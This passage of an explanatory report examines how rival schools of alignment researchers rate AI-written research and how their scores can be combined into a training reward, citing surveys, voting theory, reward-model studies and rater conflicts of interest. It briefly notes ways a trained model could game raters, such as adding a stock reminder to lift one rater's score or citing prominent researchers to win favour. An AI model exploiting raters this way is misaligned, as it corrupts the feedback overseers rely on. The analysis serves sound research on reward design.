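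Almost all of the respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI safety, so researchers who don't read the forum are probably underrepresented. AE Studio also has a stake in how the results are interpreted, because it pursues neglected approaches that Berg and colleagues say would mostly count as theory. They suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker and easier to measure. The respondents generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. A reward based on their average opinion would therefore push an AI towards a mix of research that they consider inadequate.

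A 2026 survey shows how much a panel's average rating can depend on who is on the panel. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked 14 researchers and then readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to rate statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One statement was that additional work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than additional work on x-risks (risks of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). The researchers' average was +1.2 and the forum readers' was −1.2.

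Howie Lempel objected in a comment that about five of the 14 panellists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, that another focused on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), and that at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He thought nobody would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards s-risks, but said it helps to include people who have thought deeply about the subject.

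The people who know an approach best tend to think it worthwhile, so a panel of specialists is likely to favour it, while a broader panel may not understand it. The same problem would arise with agent foundations.

The 14 panelists were also divided. Their answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, so their average has a standard error of about 0.86, and a similar panel could easily have averaged near zero. The gap between the panel and the community on this statement was also the largest in the survey, so chance may have widened it. The community was self-selected too, although CaML also advertised the survey elsewhere.

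Some apparent disagreement came from the wording of the question. When CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, people who agreed tended to compare the attention it gets with the scale of the suffering, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people give it. If two raters read "important" differently, clearer instructions could bring their scores closer without changing either person's views.

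The gap may be wider if a developer who is short of raters turns to AI researchers in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among other academics and 3.57 in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship. Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments, since 63% of all respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

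### How the mix of raters decides the reward

Suppose raters from school X give output A a 5 and output B a 3, while raters from school Y give A a 2 and B a 4. If a share p of the raters comes from school X, the mean scores are

A: 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

B: 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p

A has the higher mean only if 2 + 3p > 4 − p, which requires p > 1/2. The table shows the results for a panel of ten. The last column uses the simple version of training from the example of safe and contested plans, again starting with equal shares of both kinds.

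| Raters from school X | Mean score of A | Mean score of B | Share of outputs like A after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | less than 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 98% |
| 7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | more than 99.9% |

If two of the ten raters switch from school Y to school X, the model goes from almost never producing outputs like A to almost always producing them. Real training would probably be less extreme, but whether it moved the model toward or away from outputs like A would still depend on the panel. Nobody in the example made an error, so more ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't change this.

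The threshold is one half because each school prefers its favourite by 2 points. In general, A wins if

p > d_Y / (d_X + d_Y)

where d_X is the number of points by which school X prefers A, and d_Y the number by which school Y prefers B. If the raters from school Y gave A a 1 instead of a 2, d_Y would rise to 3 and A would need more than 60% of the raters. A school whose members use more extreme scores therefore gets more influence over the reward.

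If a developer recruited raters in proportion to the size of each school, some schools would have almost no raters. For example, ten people picked at random from the 2025 list of technical AI safety researchers would have an 87% chance of including none of the eight who work on agent foundations. Recruiting equal numbers from each school would give those eight far more influence per person than researchers in larger schools. Either way, the developer has to decide how much weight each school's scores deserve when combining them.

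### A measured parallel in psychiatry

No study seems to have measured how much ratings of individual pieces of alignment research depend on the rater's school of thought. The closest parallel is a mental health study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from users with mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising, they separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the potential for harm.

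The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists each described a different clinical approach. One cared most about whether a response could hurt someone. Another asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The third focused on cultural context and whether the AI was clear about its limits.

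The psychiatrists agreed least on how well a response made clear the limits of what an AI can offer (ICC 0.087). The third psychiatrist said they gave a high score only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and they gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The first was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first had given a 4.

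Some of this low agreement arises because some raters are harsher than others, and the type of ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. Ye and Benton's training loop compares scores only within a group, which would remove such a gap. It would also make the third psychiatrist's scores on this factor almost irrelevant at first, since nearly all of them were the same. But if the model happened to add the reminder, that psychiatrist's score would jump, and the model could learn to add it every time.

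Harshness can't explain all of the differences between the raters. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for clarity about limits had a correlation of 0.90, while the correlations for the other two were 0.40 and 0.05. The three seem to have had different ideas of how the qualities of a good response fit together, and adding or subtracting points to correct for harshness wouldn't change that.

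The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, however, so it can't separate the effect of an approach from one person's habits. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they gave their ratings and may have rationalised them. Nobody rated the same response twice, so it is unclear how consistent each psychiatrist was.

To measure how much a rater's school of thought affects alignment ratings, a developer would need several raters from each school to score the same outputs. If two interpretability researchers agreed no more often with each other than with a theorist, the disagreement would come mostly from individual differences. If they agreed much more often with each other, the mix of raters would deserve as much attention as their number.

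### Can the schools agree on rigour?

The schools may only need to agree on whether research is rigorous, even if they disagree on whether it is important. A theorist can recognise that an experiment has a proper control while thinking the question doesn't matter, and an empirical researcher can accept a proof about an idealised agent. The surveys are consistent with this, because they asked about importance and the prospects for progress, not about the quality of particular studies.

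The psychiatrists' ratings are a reason not to rely too much on separate scores for each factor. Their ICC for correctness, meaning conformity to clinical evidence, was only 0.204, lower than for active listening (0.295) or for practical and encouraging advice (0.274). Their scores for the severity of a possible harm and for its likelihood also had a correlation of 0.91, although these are different things. Alignment researchers' scores for rigour could likewise follow their opinion of the topic.

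How well the schools can agree on rigour probably depends on the claim. Suppose a paper reports that a lie detector caught 95% of the lies a model told in a test. Researchers from every school can check whether the test included kinds of lies the detector had never seen, and they should reach the same answer. But if the paper concludes that the detector would work on a much more capable AI, its evidence is strong only if that AI would lie in a similar way. An empirical researcher may find that assumption reasonable while a pessimist sees it as the paper's main flaw, and each would consider their view a judgement of rigour.

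Conceptual arguments are even harder to rate, because they often depend on premises that one school accepts and another rejects. Raters from different schools might agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is useful to know, but disagree about whether the argument is sound.

Separate scores would still help, because a reward could penalise bad work of any kind without taking sides between schools. But they wouldn't settle which good work to reward. If every rater gave outputs A and B a 4 for rigour, and the earlier scores were for importance alone, averaging the two scores would halve the gap between A and B, but A would still win only if more than half the raters came from school X. As training makes the model's work more rigorous, more of the differences in reward will come from importance scores, which depend most on the mix of raters.

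Scoring rigour and importance separately would also let junior researchers rate rigour while the few senior people in each school rate importance. However, many of those seniors would be rating work in the area they chose for their own careers.

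## How can ratings from rival schools be combined into one reward?

A developer who combines several schools' ratings into one number gives each school some weight, intentionally or not. That weight depends on the choice of raters and the method used to combine their ratings.

### Who gets a seat

Recruiting raters in proportion to the size of each school favours approaches that are already popular. It also means that hiring affects what counts as good research, because a company that expands its interpretability team increases that school's share of the raters. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an extreme version without raters, in which a reward model is trained on citations and then used to train an AI to propose research ideas. The reward model kept its advantage on papers matched by topic, so it learned more than which topics are popular. But when papers on different topics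 are compared, a large school has an advantage because it has more people to cite its work.

Giving each school the same number of raters protects small schools, but it makes the result depend heavily on what counts as a school. Suppose a panel of 12 has four seats each for empirical researchers, interpretability researchers and theorists. If the developer decides to count AI control as a separate school from empirical research, each of the four schools gets three seats. Researchers who test current models now have six seats instead of four, although no one's views have changed. The people who define the schools usually belong to one of them.

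A developer could instead give more weight to raters who have judged well in the past. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that elections treat all voters alike but that AI developers might have reason not to. If raters make independent errors when choosing between two plans, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

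weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, about twice the 0.41 given to a rater who is right 60% of the time. Telling these two raters apart takes many predictions, since a record of 20 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The method also favours schools whose predictions can be checked soon. A theorist who makes claims about superintelligent systems can't build a record from one-week experiments, as an empirical researcher can.

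Conitzer and colleagues also suggest elections that give groups of voters seats in proportion to their votes. Researchers would then sort themselves into schools, so the developer wouldn't have to define any, but small schools would again get few seats.

### What ordinary reward modelling does

Most reward models treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true answer (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). When raters give scores, the model learns roughly the average score. For pairwise comparisons, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled data ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule.

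The Borda count of an output is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other outputs. Suppose six empirical researchers and four theorists judge three plans, and plan C is a slightly weaker version of plan B:

| Plan | Score from each empirical researcher | Score from each theorist | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 0.70 |
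| C | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.20 |

Plan A has the highest average score, and six of the ten raters prefer it to B. But B has the highest Borda count, because four raters prefer it to A and all ten prefer it to C. When we fit the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, B's reward is about 0.3 higher than A's. Without C, A's reward would be 0.4 higher than B's.

The fit adjusts the rewards until each plan's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the plans have the same order by reward as by win rate.

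An AI that writes many variants of the same plan will often produce copies like plan C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that are similar to many others, but someone has to decide when two plans count as similar.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly. A small school with a serious objection to a popular method could lose in the same way.

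If disagreement is the same kind of random noise for every output, the Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by average score. But rival schools disagree about some plans and not others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this results in the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. Plan A would win, but a 6–4 split would count the same as 10–0. As long as the empirical researchers vote together, the theorists' votes would have no effect.

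Real reward models only approximate these rules, because they score every output with the same set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can lead a model to give the higher reward to an output that every rater likes less than the alternative.

### Why another voting rule won't settle it

Conitzer and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to explain the limits of rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. We might want such a rule to handle any set of rankings, to put one option above another if everyone does, and to order any two options based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that any rule that meets all three conditions lets one person dictate the result. The Borda count has no dictator, but its order for two options can depend on how people rank a third.

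Other rules have different flaws. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner.

Averaging scores gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. By giving it a 0, this rater can pull the average down from 5 to 4. The median would be 6 either way, so the rater would gain nothing by exaggerating. But in the table above, each plan's median is the empirical researchers' score, so using the median would ignore the theorists' scores completely.

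### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training adjusts both to fit the raters' choices:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a plan wins about as often against excellent plans as against poor ones, the best fit gives it a large σ, a sign that raters disagree about it.

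They tested this on a public dataset of chatbot responses. Raters had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the training data didn't show the reward model which. Differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model was trained only on helpfulness ratings, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness ratings, and 53% when it was trained on both. The method had therefore detected that the raters were using two standards.

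Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used it to judge each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, it scored the harmful reply above a safe one 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain after training.

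The method shows how much raters disagree, but not who disagrees or why. Using the bottom of the distribution makes sense for a safety assessment, where one school's serious objection should count. For research ideas, it would penalise almost everything that any school dislikes.

### A reward model for each school

If the developer records each rater's school, it can train one reward model per school and combine their predictions using weights. In the example, the empirical researchers prefer plan A to plan B by 3 points and the theorists prefer B to A by 4, so A wins if the empirical school's weight is above 4/7, or about 57%. The developer still has to choose the weight, but everyone can see the choice, and changing it requires no new ratings. Putting the schools' scores on the same scale also stops a school from gaining influence by scoring more extremely.

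No study seems to have combined ratings from rival schools of alignment researchers into one reward, but recent experiments have done it with individuals. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. For the first PhD researcher, the model trained on their own scores put pairs of ideas in the right order 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained on the other PhD researcher's scores. For the second, the figures were 80% and 75%. Reward models trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were right only 54% and 46% of the time, though they also had different input.

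The small gap between the two people suggests that personal reward models add little when raters have similar tastes. Data from two people also can't show how far apart rival schools would be.

Gu and colleagues then trained a small idea-writing model on each reward model. The three AI raters compared ideas from their own model with ideas from the other two AI raters' models, and preferred the other models' ideas in only 3% to 37% of cases. The two PhD researchers instead compared their own model's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One preferred their own model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17, which could be due to chance.

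A reward for taste also needs separate quality checks. One version of the system had no penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing an infeasible study. The AI rater whose taste the system was trained on preferred ideas from the full version, which had these penalties, in 69 of 76 comparisons.

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, found a similar advantage for models of individual experts in about 3,100 expert scores of product ideas. The experts used the same rubric, but their agreement was often close to zero. A language model that had seen an expert's earlier scores usually predicted that expert's new scores better than a model that had seen other experts' scores. Some of the improvement may come from learning how harsh the expert is, and Ye and Benton's loop would subtract that harshness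 anyway.

Small schools may not have enough people to train a reward model. Ye and Benton suggest starting with at least 1,000 ratings, or 125 from each of the eight agent foundations researchers on the 2025 list. The method in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer. An AI first scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and the system learns how researchers generally weigh them. It then adjusts the weights to fit one researcher's choices and adds rules for choices the weights can't explain. Fan and colleagues report that 15 comparisons per researcher were enough to capture opposite preferences between the same proposals. But they tested the method mainly on quantum research, and the system can only learn preferences that its criteria and rules can express.

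A developer can also combine ratings without defining schools or labelling raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions that reproduces the split among raters. If 40% of raters prefer plan B to plan A, about 40% of the functions should score B higher. The resulting functions may not match any school that researchers would recognise.

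### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict whether each person in a large dataset would judge an online comment toxic. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted verdicts within each, and reports the median of the averages.

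Juries chosen by 18 moderators of online communities changed 14% of the system's verdicts. The system's average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels. It also predicted the pooled labels better than standard models did, so recording who gave each rating can help even if the developer only wants the average.

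The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the example with plans A and B, replacing one of the six empirical researchers with a theorist would make B the winner, so the developer would know that the choice depends on one juror.

Alignment has far fewer raters than an online toxicity dataset. Repeatedly drawing agent foundations jurors from a pool of eight would mostly produce the same people. The jurors' verdicts are also only predictions, so a model trained on them could learn to exploit their errors.

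### Rewarding what opposed camps both approve

The simplest rule of this kind gives each plan the lowest score it received from any school. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a similar rule, max-min agreement, which ranks statements by their lowest approval rate in any group. In the example, the lowest scores are 3 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so B wins regardless of how many raters each school has.

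Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, does something similar without naming the groups in advance. Users rate notes that other users have attached to posts. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts user u's rating of note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term is large if the user's position f_u matches the note's slant f_n. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the system learns the positions from the votes alone, by finding the divide that best explains them. A note gets the label "helpful" only if i_n is at least 0.40.

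Suppose only empirical researchers have rated a plan, and they all love it. The formula could attribute their praise to the plan's quality (i_n) or to its fit with their school (f_n). It penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n (0.15 compared with 0.03), so if the empirical researchers are at position +1, it attributes only about a sixth of the praise to quality. If theorists at position −1 love the plan too, a fit with one school can't explain both sets of ratings, and nearly all the praise goes to quality.

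*Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, reports surveys in which people of different political affiliations found the notes the system chose more helpful than those chosen by a method without this feature.

Research schools may not fit the formula as well as political parties do. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's version has only one axis of disagreement, to avoid overfitting. Alignment researchers disagree about whether current models are good evidence about future ones and about whether theory can help. If the axis captures only the first disagreement, a plan could score well even if every theorist dislikes it. The formula also needs raters from opposing camps to judge the same plans, whereas training on expert ratings is usually most efficient with one rater per plan. Raters can also coordinate their votes, the subject of *Gaming Consensus* (2026), and this may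 be easier in a small field where most people know each other.

Requiring approval from every school suits judgements of rigour, on which the schools may be able to agree. Requiring it for judgements of importance would discourage the AI from pursuing any school's most distinctive ideas.

### Funding what one recommender values

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes an "S-process" in which each recommender states how much they value giving each application another dollar, depending on how much it already has. Recommenders can adjust these values after discussing the applications. Funders similarly state how much they value deferring to each recommender.

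Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for an interpretability project at 9 points per dollar, the next $100,000 at 4, and the first $100,000 for a theory project at 6. If she has $200,000 to direct, each project gets $100,000. Another recommender can support a control project that she considers worthless. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the Fund designed the process to favour applications that excite at least one recommender over those that excite all of them.

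This would be as easy to exploit as a champion's vote if it were used as a reward. The idea that each extra dollar is worth less may be more useful. Suppose the reward for an empirical plan is 6 × (1 − s), where s is the share of the model's plans that are empirical, and the reward for a theoretical plan is 4 × s. Training increases s as long as empirical plans earn more, so the model would settle on 60% empirical plans, where the two rewards are equal. With fixed rewards of 6 and 4, theoretical plans would nearly disappear.

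Nobody seems to have trained a model this way. The developer would have to classify every plan, and the recommenders would have to say how quickly the value of each kind of plan falls.

### Training an AI researcher for each school

A developer could also train a separate AI researcher for each school instead of combining the ratings. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up so that nobody eats somewhere they dislike. Separate models would also guard against what Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse, in which strong optimisation narrows a model's output to a few types that score well. Training one per school may not be very expensive, since Gu and colleagues trained their idea-writing models by adding a small set of adjustable weights to the same 8-billion-parameter model.

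The benefit depends on how uncertain the developer is about which school is right. Suppose there are four schools, only one of which has an approach that can work, and that the chance of success with the right approach is the square root of its share of the computing budget. If each school is equally likely to be right, spending everything on one gives a 25% chance of success, while splitting the budget equally gives

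4 × 0.25 × √0.25 = 50%

But if one school has a 70% chance of being right and the others have 10% each, splitting the budget equally still gives a 50% chance of success, compared with 70% for spending it all on the favourite. The best split gives the favourite about 94% of the budget and raises the chance only to 72%. If the chance of success were proportional to the budget, splitting it would never help.

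The developer therefore has to divide the computing budget among the AI researchers, which again means deciding how much weight each school gets. But a mistake is easier to correct, because shifting budget to another AI researcher is simpler than restoring ideas that a single model has stopped producing.

Separate training also removes a check on each school. An AI trained only by theorists would learn which errors theorists overlook, and no empirical researcher would catch them. Halpern and colleagues mention a related worry that personalised AI can reinforce people's existing views. Raters from other schools could therefore check a random sample of each AI's work for errors, without scoring its importance. The AIs would also share blind spots if they all started from the same base model.

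Conitzer and colleagues add that several AI systems with different goals might come into conflict. This seems less of a concern while the AIs only write research plans and papers. Safety assessments are harder, because the developer needs a single answer about whether to deploy a model. Each school's AI could write its own assessment and criticise the others', but people would still have to decide which objections are serious enough to stop deployment.

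## What interests do expert raters have in the scores they give?

The people who decide whether an objection to a safety assessment should stop a deployment may work for the company that wants to deploy the model. Those who do have a conflict of interest, meaning a reason other than the quality of the work to want a particular score. This can bias their scores even if they are honest, because people who gain from a conclusion can sincerely find the arguments for it more convincing.

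Raters of AI-written alignment research could have several interests in the scores they give. Some would have no effect in Ye and Benton's training loop, because it subtracts each group's average score.

| Rater's interest | How it could bend a score | Does subtracting the group's average remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the developer | Higher scores for its models' work, especially for assessments that would allow a release | Yes for plans, no for a single safety assessment |
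| Has an agenda or publications at stake | Higher scores for work that extends or cites the rater's own, lower for work that attacks it | Only if all the plans do this equally |
| Depends on the same few donors as other raters | Leniency towards approaches those donors support | Only if all the plans use the same approach |
| Could lose work to the trained model | Lower scores for AI-written plans | Yes if the rater marks them all down equally |

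A rater who marks down only the best plan in a group, because it makes her feel replaceable, can push it below a worse one. She could also score honestly but leave out of her report the criticism that would teach the model most. Averaging scores across raters does less to fix the donor problem, because several raters may share it.

### Staff as judges of their own company's model

AI companies already use their employees' judgements as safety evidence. Anthropic surveyed staff for the system cards of Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.6. For the Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had modestly better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely. Anthropic contacted the other five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

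METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised this in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide the model's safety level. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

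Following up with only the people who gave one of the answers can distort a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model is dangerous, but two of them tick the wrong box, as do two of the other 12. The survey still shows the correct total of four worried employees. If the company then questions only the four who appear worried, it finds two mistakes and reports two worried employees instead of four.

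Social pressure may add to this. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw a "clear potential for groupthink" in the survey. But if staff at different employers give different ratings, that doesn't prove a conflict of interest. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI raised the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate AI's effect on their productivity.

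### Reviewers who know the field also favour it

Excluding everyone who has an interest in the scores also excludes people with relevant knowledge. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The details below come from the paper's 2013 draft, so the published figures may differ slightly.

Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that reviewed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members. Permanent members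 have more influence than temporary ones but similar publication records, so being close to more of them shouldn't be a sign of a better application.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished, so she matched applications to articles that were published too soon for the grant to have affected them, and counted their later citations.

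Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to bias, which is as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were also better at telling good work from bad when a permanent member was close to the applicant. For these applicants, 100 more future citations were associated with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding, compared with 0.67 points for others.

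Li estimates that treating close applicants like other applicants would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports the published article's estimate as about 3%. The advantage of keeping these reviewers is therefore small, and the estimate depends on citations being a good measure of quality.

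Expertise can also make reviewers harsher. In the medical school competition that Boudreau and colleagues ran, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Experts may see more faults in work they know well. Whether this outweighs their wish to see the field funded could depend on what they stand to gain.

In Li's model, biased advice can still be useful. A committee funds a project only if it expects the quality to exceed some bar U, and a reviewer with bias B recommends any project in their own area with quality above U − B. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the reviewer can see it exactly, and the bar is 60. A reviewer with a bias of 20 recommends everything above 40, and these projects average 70, so the committee should still follow the advice. With a bias of 40, the recommended projects average 60, which is no higher than the bar, so the advice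 is worthless. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how large a rater's bias is.

A small bias could do more harm in training than it does at the NIH, because a model can move all its plans into a favoured field much more easily than scientists can change fields. Grouping plans by field would partly solve this. If all eight plans in a group belong to the same field, a rater's general fondness for that field cancels out, but their knowledge still helps to rank the plans. Specialists could compare plans within their own field, and people with no stake in a field could decide how much work it deserves.

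### Do reviewers reward authors who cite them?

Authors can easily flatter a rater by citing their work. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) studied initial reviews at ICML 2020 and at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. It compared reviewers whose work a paper cited with other reviewers of the same paper, which controls for differences in quality between papers. It also adjusted for reviewers' expertise, seniority and interest in the paper.

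At EC, citing a reviewer raised that reviewer's score by an average of 0.23 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.40. At ICML, which used a six-point scale, the increase was 0.16, or 0.42 in a stricter comparison that included only 60 papers. A full extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 points would move it up by only 2% or 3%. The study was observational, so cited reviewers may have been more lenient for some other reason.

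A newer study found no such advantage in first reviews. Barnett's *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* analysed 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish all reviews and article versions. Reviewers whose work the first version cited were, if anything, slightly less likely to approve it. In later versions, however, they approved 60% of the time, compared with 48% for other reviewers.

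Barnett also looked at 441 reviews in which the reviewer cited their own work and the article had not. Reviewers approved the next version 92% of the time if the authors added a citation to the reviewer's work and 76% of the time if they didn't. Some reviewers may have given approval in exchange for the citation, but authors who added it may also have made the other changes the reviewer wanted. Reviewers who suggested other people's articles were similarly reluctant to approve, so many of the requests for self-citation were probably legitimate.

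Training resembles the later rounds more than the first, because the model gets feedback and writes again. In the simple version of training used in the example of safe and contested plans, a 0.23-point advantage for citing the rater would raise the share of plans that do so from 50% to 91% after 100 updates. A model that doesn't know who will rate a plan could still learn to cite the most prominent people in a small field.

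Developers control the text of the plans, so they can test more directly than conferences can whether raters favour work that cites them. They could add a harmless citation of the rater's work to a random half of the plans and compare the scores. If the scores differ, they could hide the names of cited authors, though a specialist will often recognise the work anyway.

### Rivals and friends

Raters may also have a reason to lower competitors' scores. If each school trained its own AI researcher and cross-school ratings decided how much computing power each one got, raters would be scoring their rivals' work. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) studies settings where people rank some of their peers and the combined rankings also determine their own rank. It evaluates a statistical test for strategic ranking, using an experiment that gave participants a reason to rank strategically.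 The test limits its false alarm rate and was good at detecting manipulation in the experiment's data.

Self-interested scoring would be harder to detect among alignment researchers, because a rater could give a rival's approach the same low score out of self-interest or sincere judgment. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) notes that a researcher from a competing paradigm may not value a study at all.

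Reviewers can also cooperate to raise scores. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described in Communications of the ACM how groups of authors had shared the titles of their anonymous submissions, volunteered to review one another's papers and praised them. Random assignment makes this harder, but it can't stop friends from reviewing one another's work in a subfield with eight researchers. Raters of AI-written plans have less reason to trade favours unless the plans build on their own projects.

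### How well do the usual safeguards work?

Requiring raters to disclose their interests takes little effort and lets the developer check for bias. Li's findings suggest that bias raises a close rater's scores for good and bad plans alike, while expertise widens the gap between the two. The developer could estimate both effects if raters with and without a stake scored some of the same plans and someone carried out those plans. The bias estimate would be an average for a group of raters, since one person's ratings are too few and too noisy to estimate that person's bias.

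Withdrawing from a decision makes sense when a rater has a large personal stake, such as shares in a company whose release depends on the assessment, but it works badly for intellectual interests. In agent foundations, for example, a rule against rating anyone whose work you have cited might leave no raters. It would be better for raters with intellectual interests to write criticism that others can check and leave the score to someone else.

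Hiding which system wrote a plan can reduce favouritism towards an employer's model. Mixing in human-written plans would also make it harder for raters worried about their jobs to mark down AI work. But raters can still tell from a plan's method which agenda it belongs to, and reviewers at ICML and EC appeared to favour papers that cited them even though the authors' names were hidden. A safety assessment can't be anonymous because it has to describe the model.

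Outside raters don't get a salary from the developer, but they may still depend on it for access. METR reviewed Anthropic's report under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff, so it couldn't fully judge how much pressure those conversations involved.

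Publishing ratings lets others look for bias, as Barnett did, but doesn't seem to prevent it, since the reviews in that study were all public. Few people may read them. A random sample of 200 were viewed an average of 1.2 times each per year. Publishing raters' names could also make junior researchers reluctant to criticise work that a possible future employer likes.

### Paying for honest ratings

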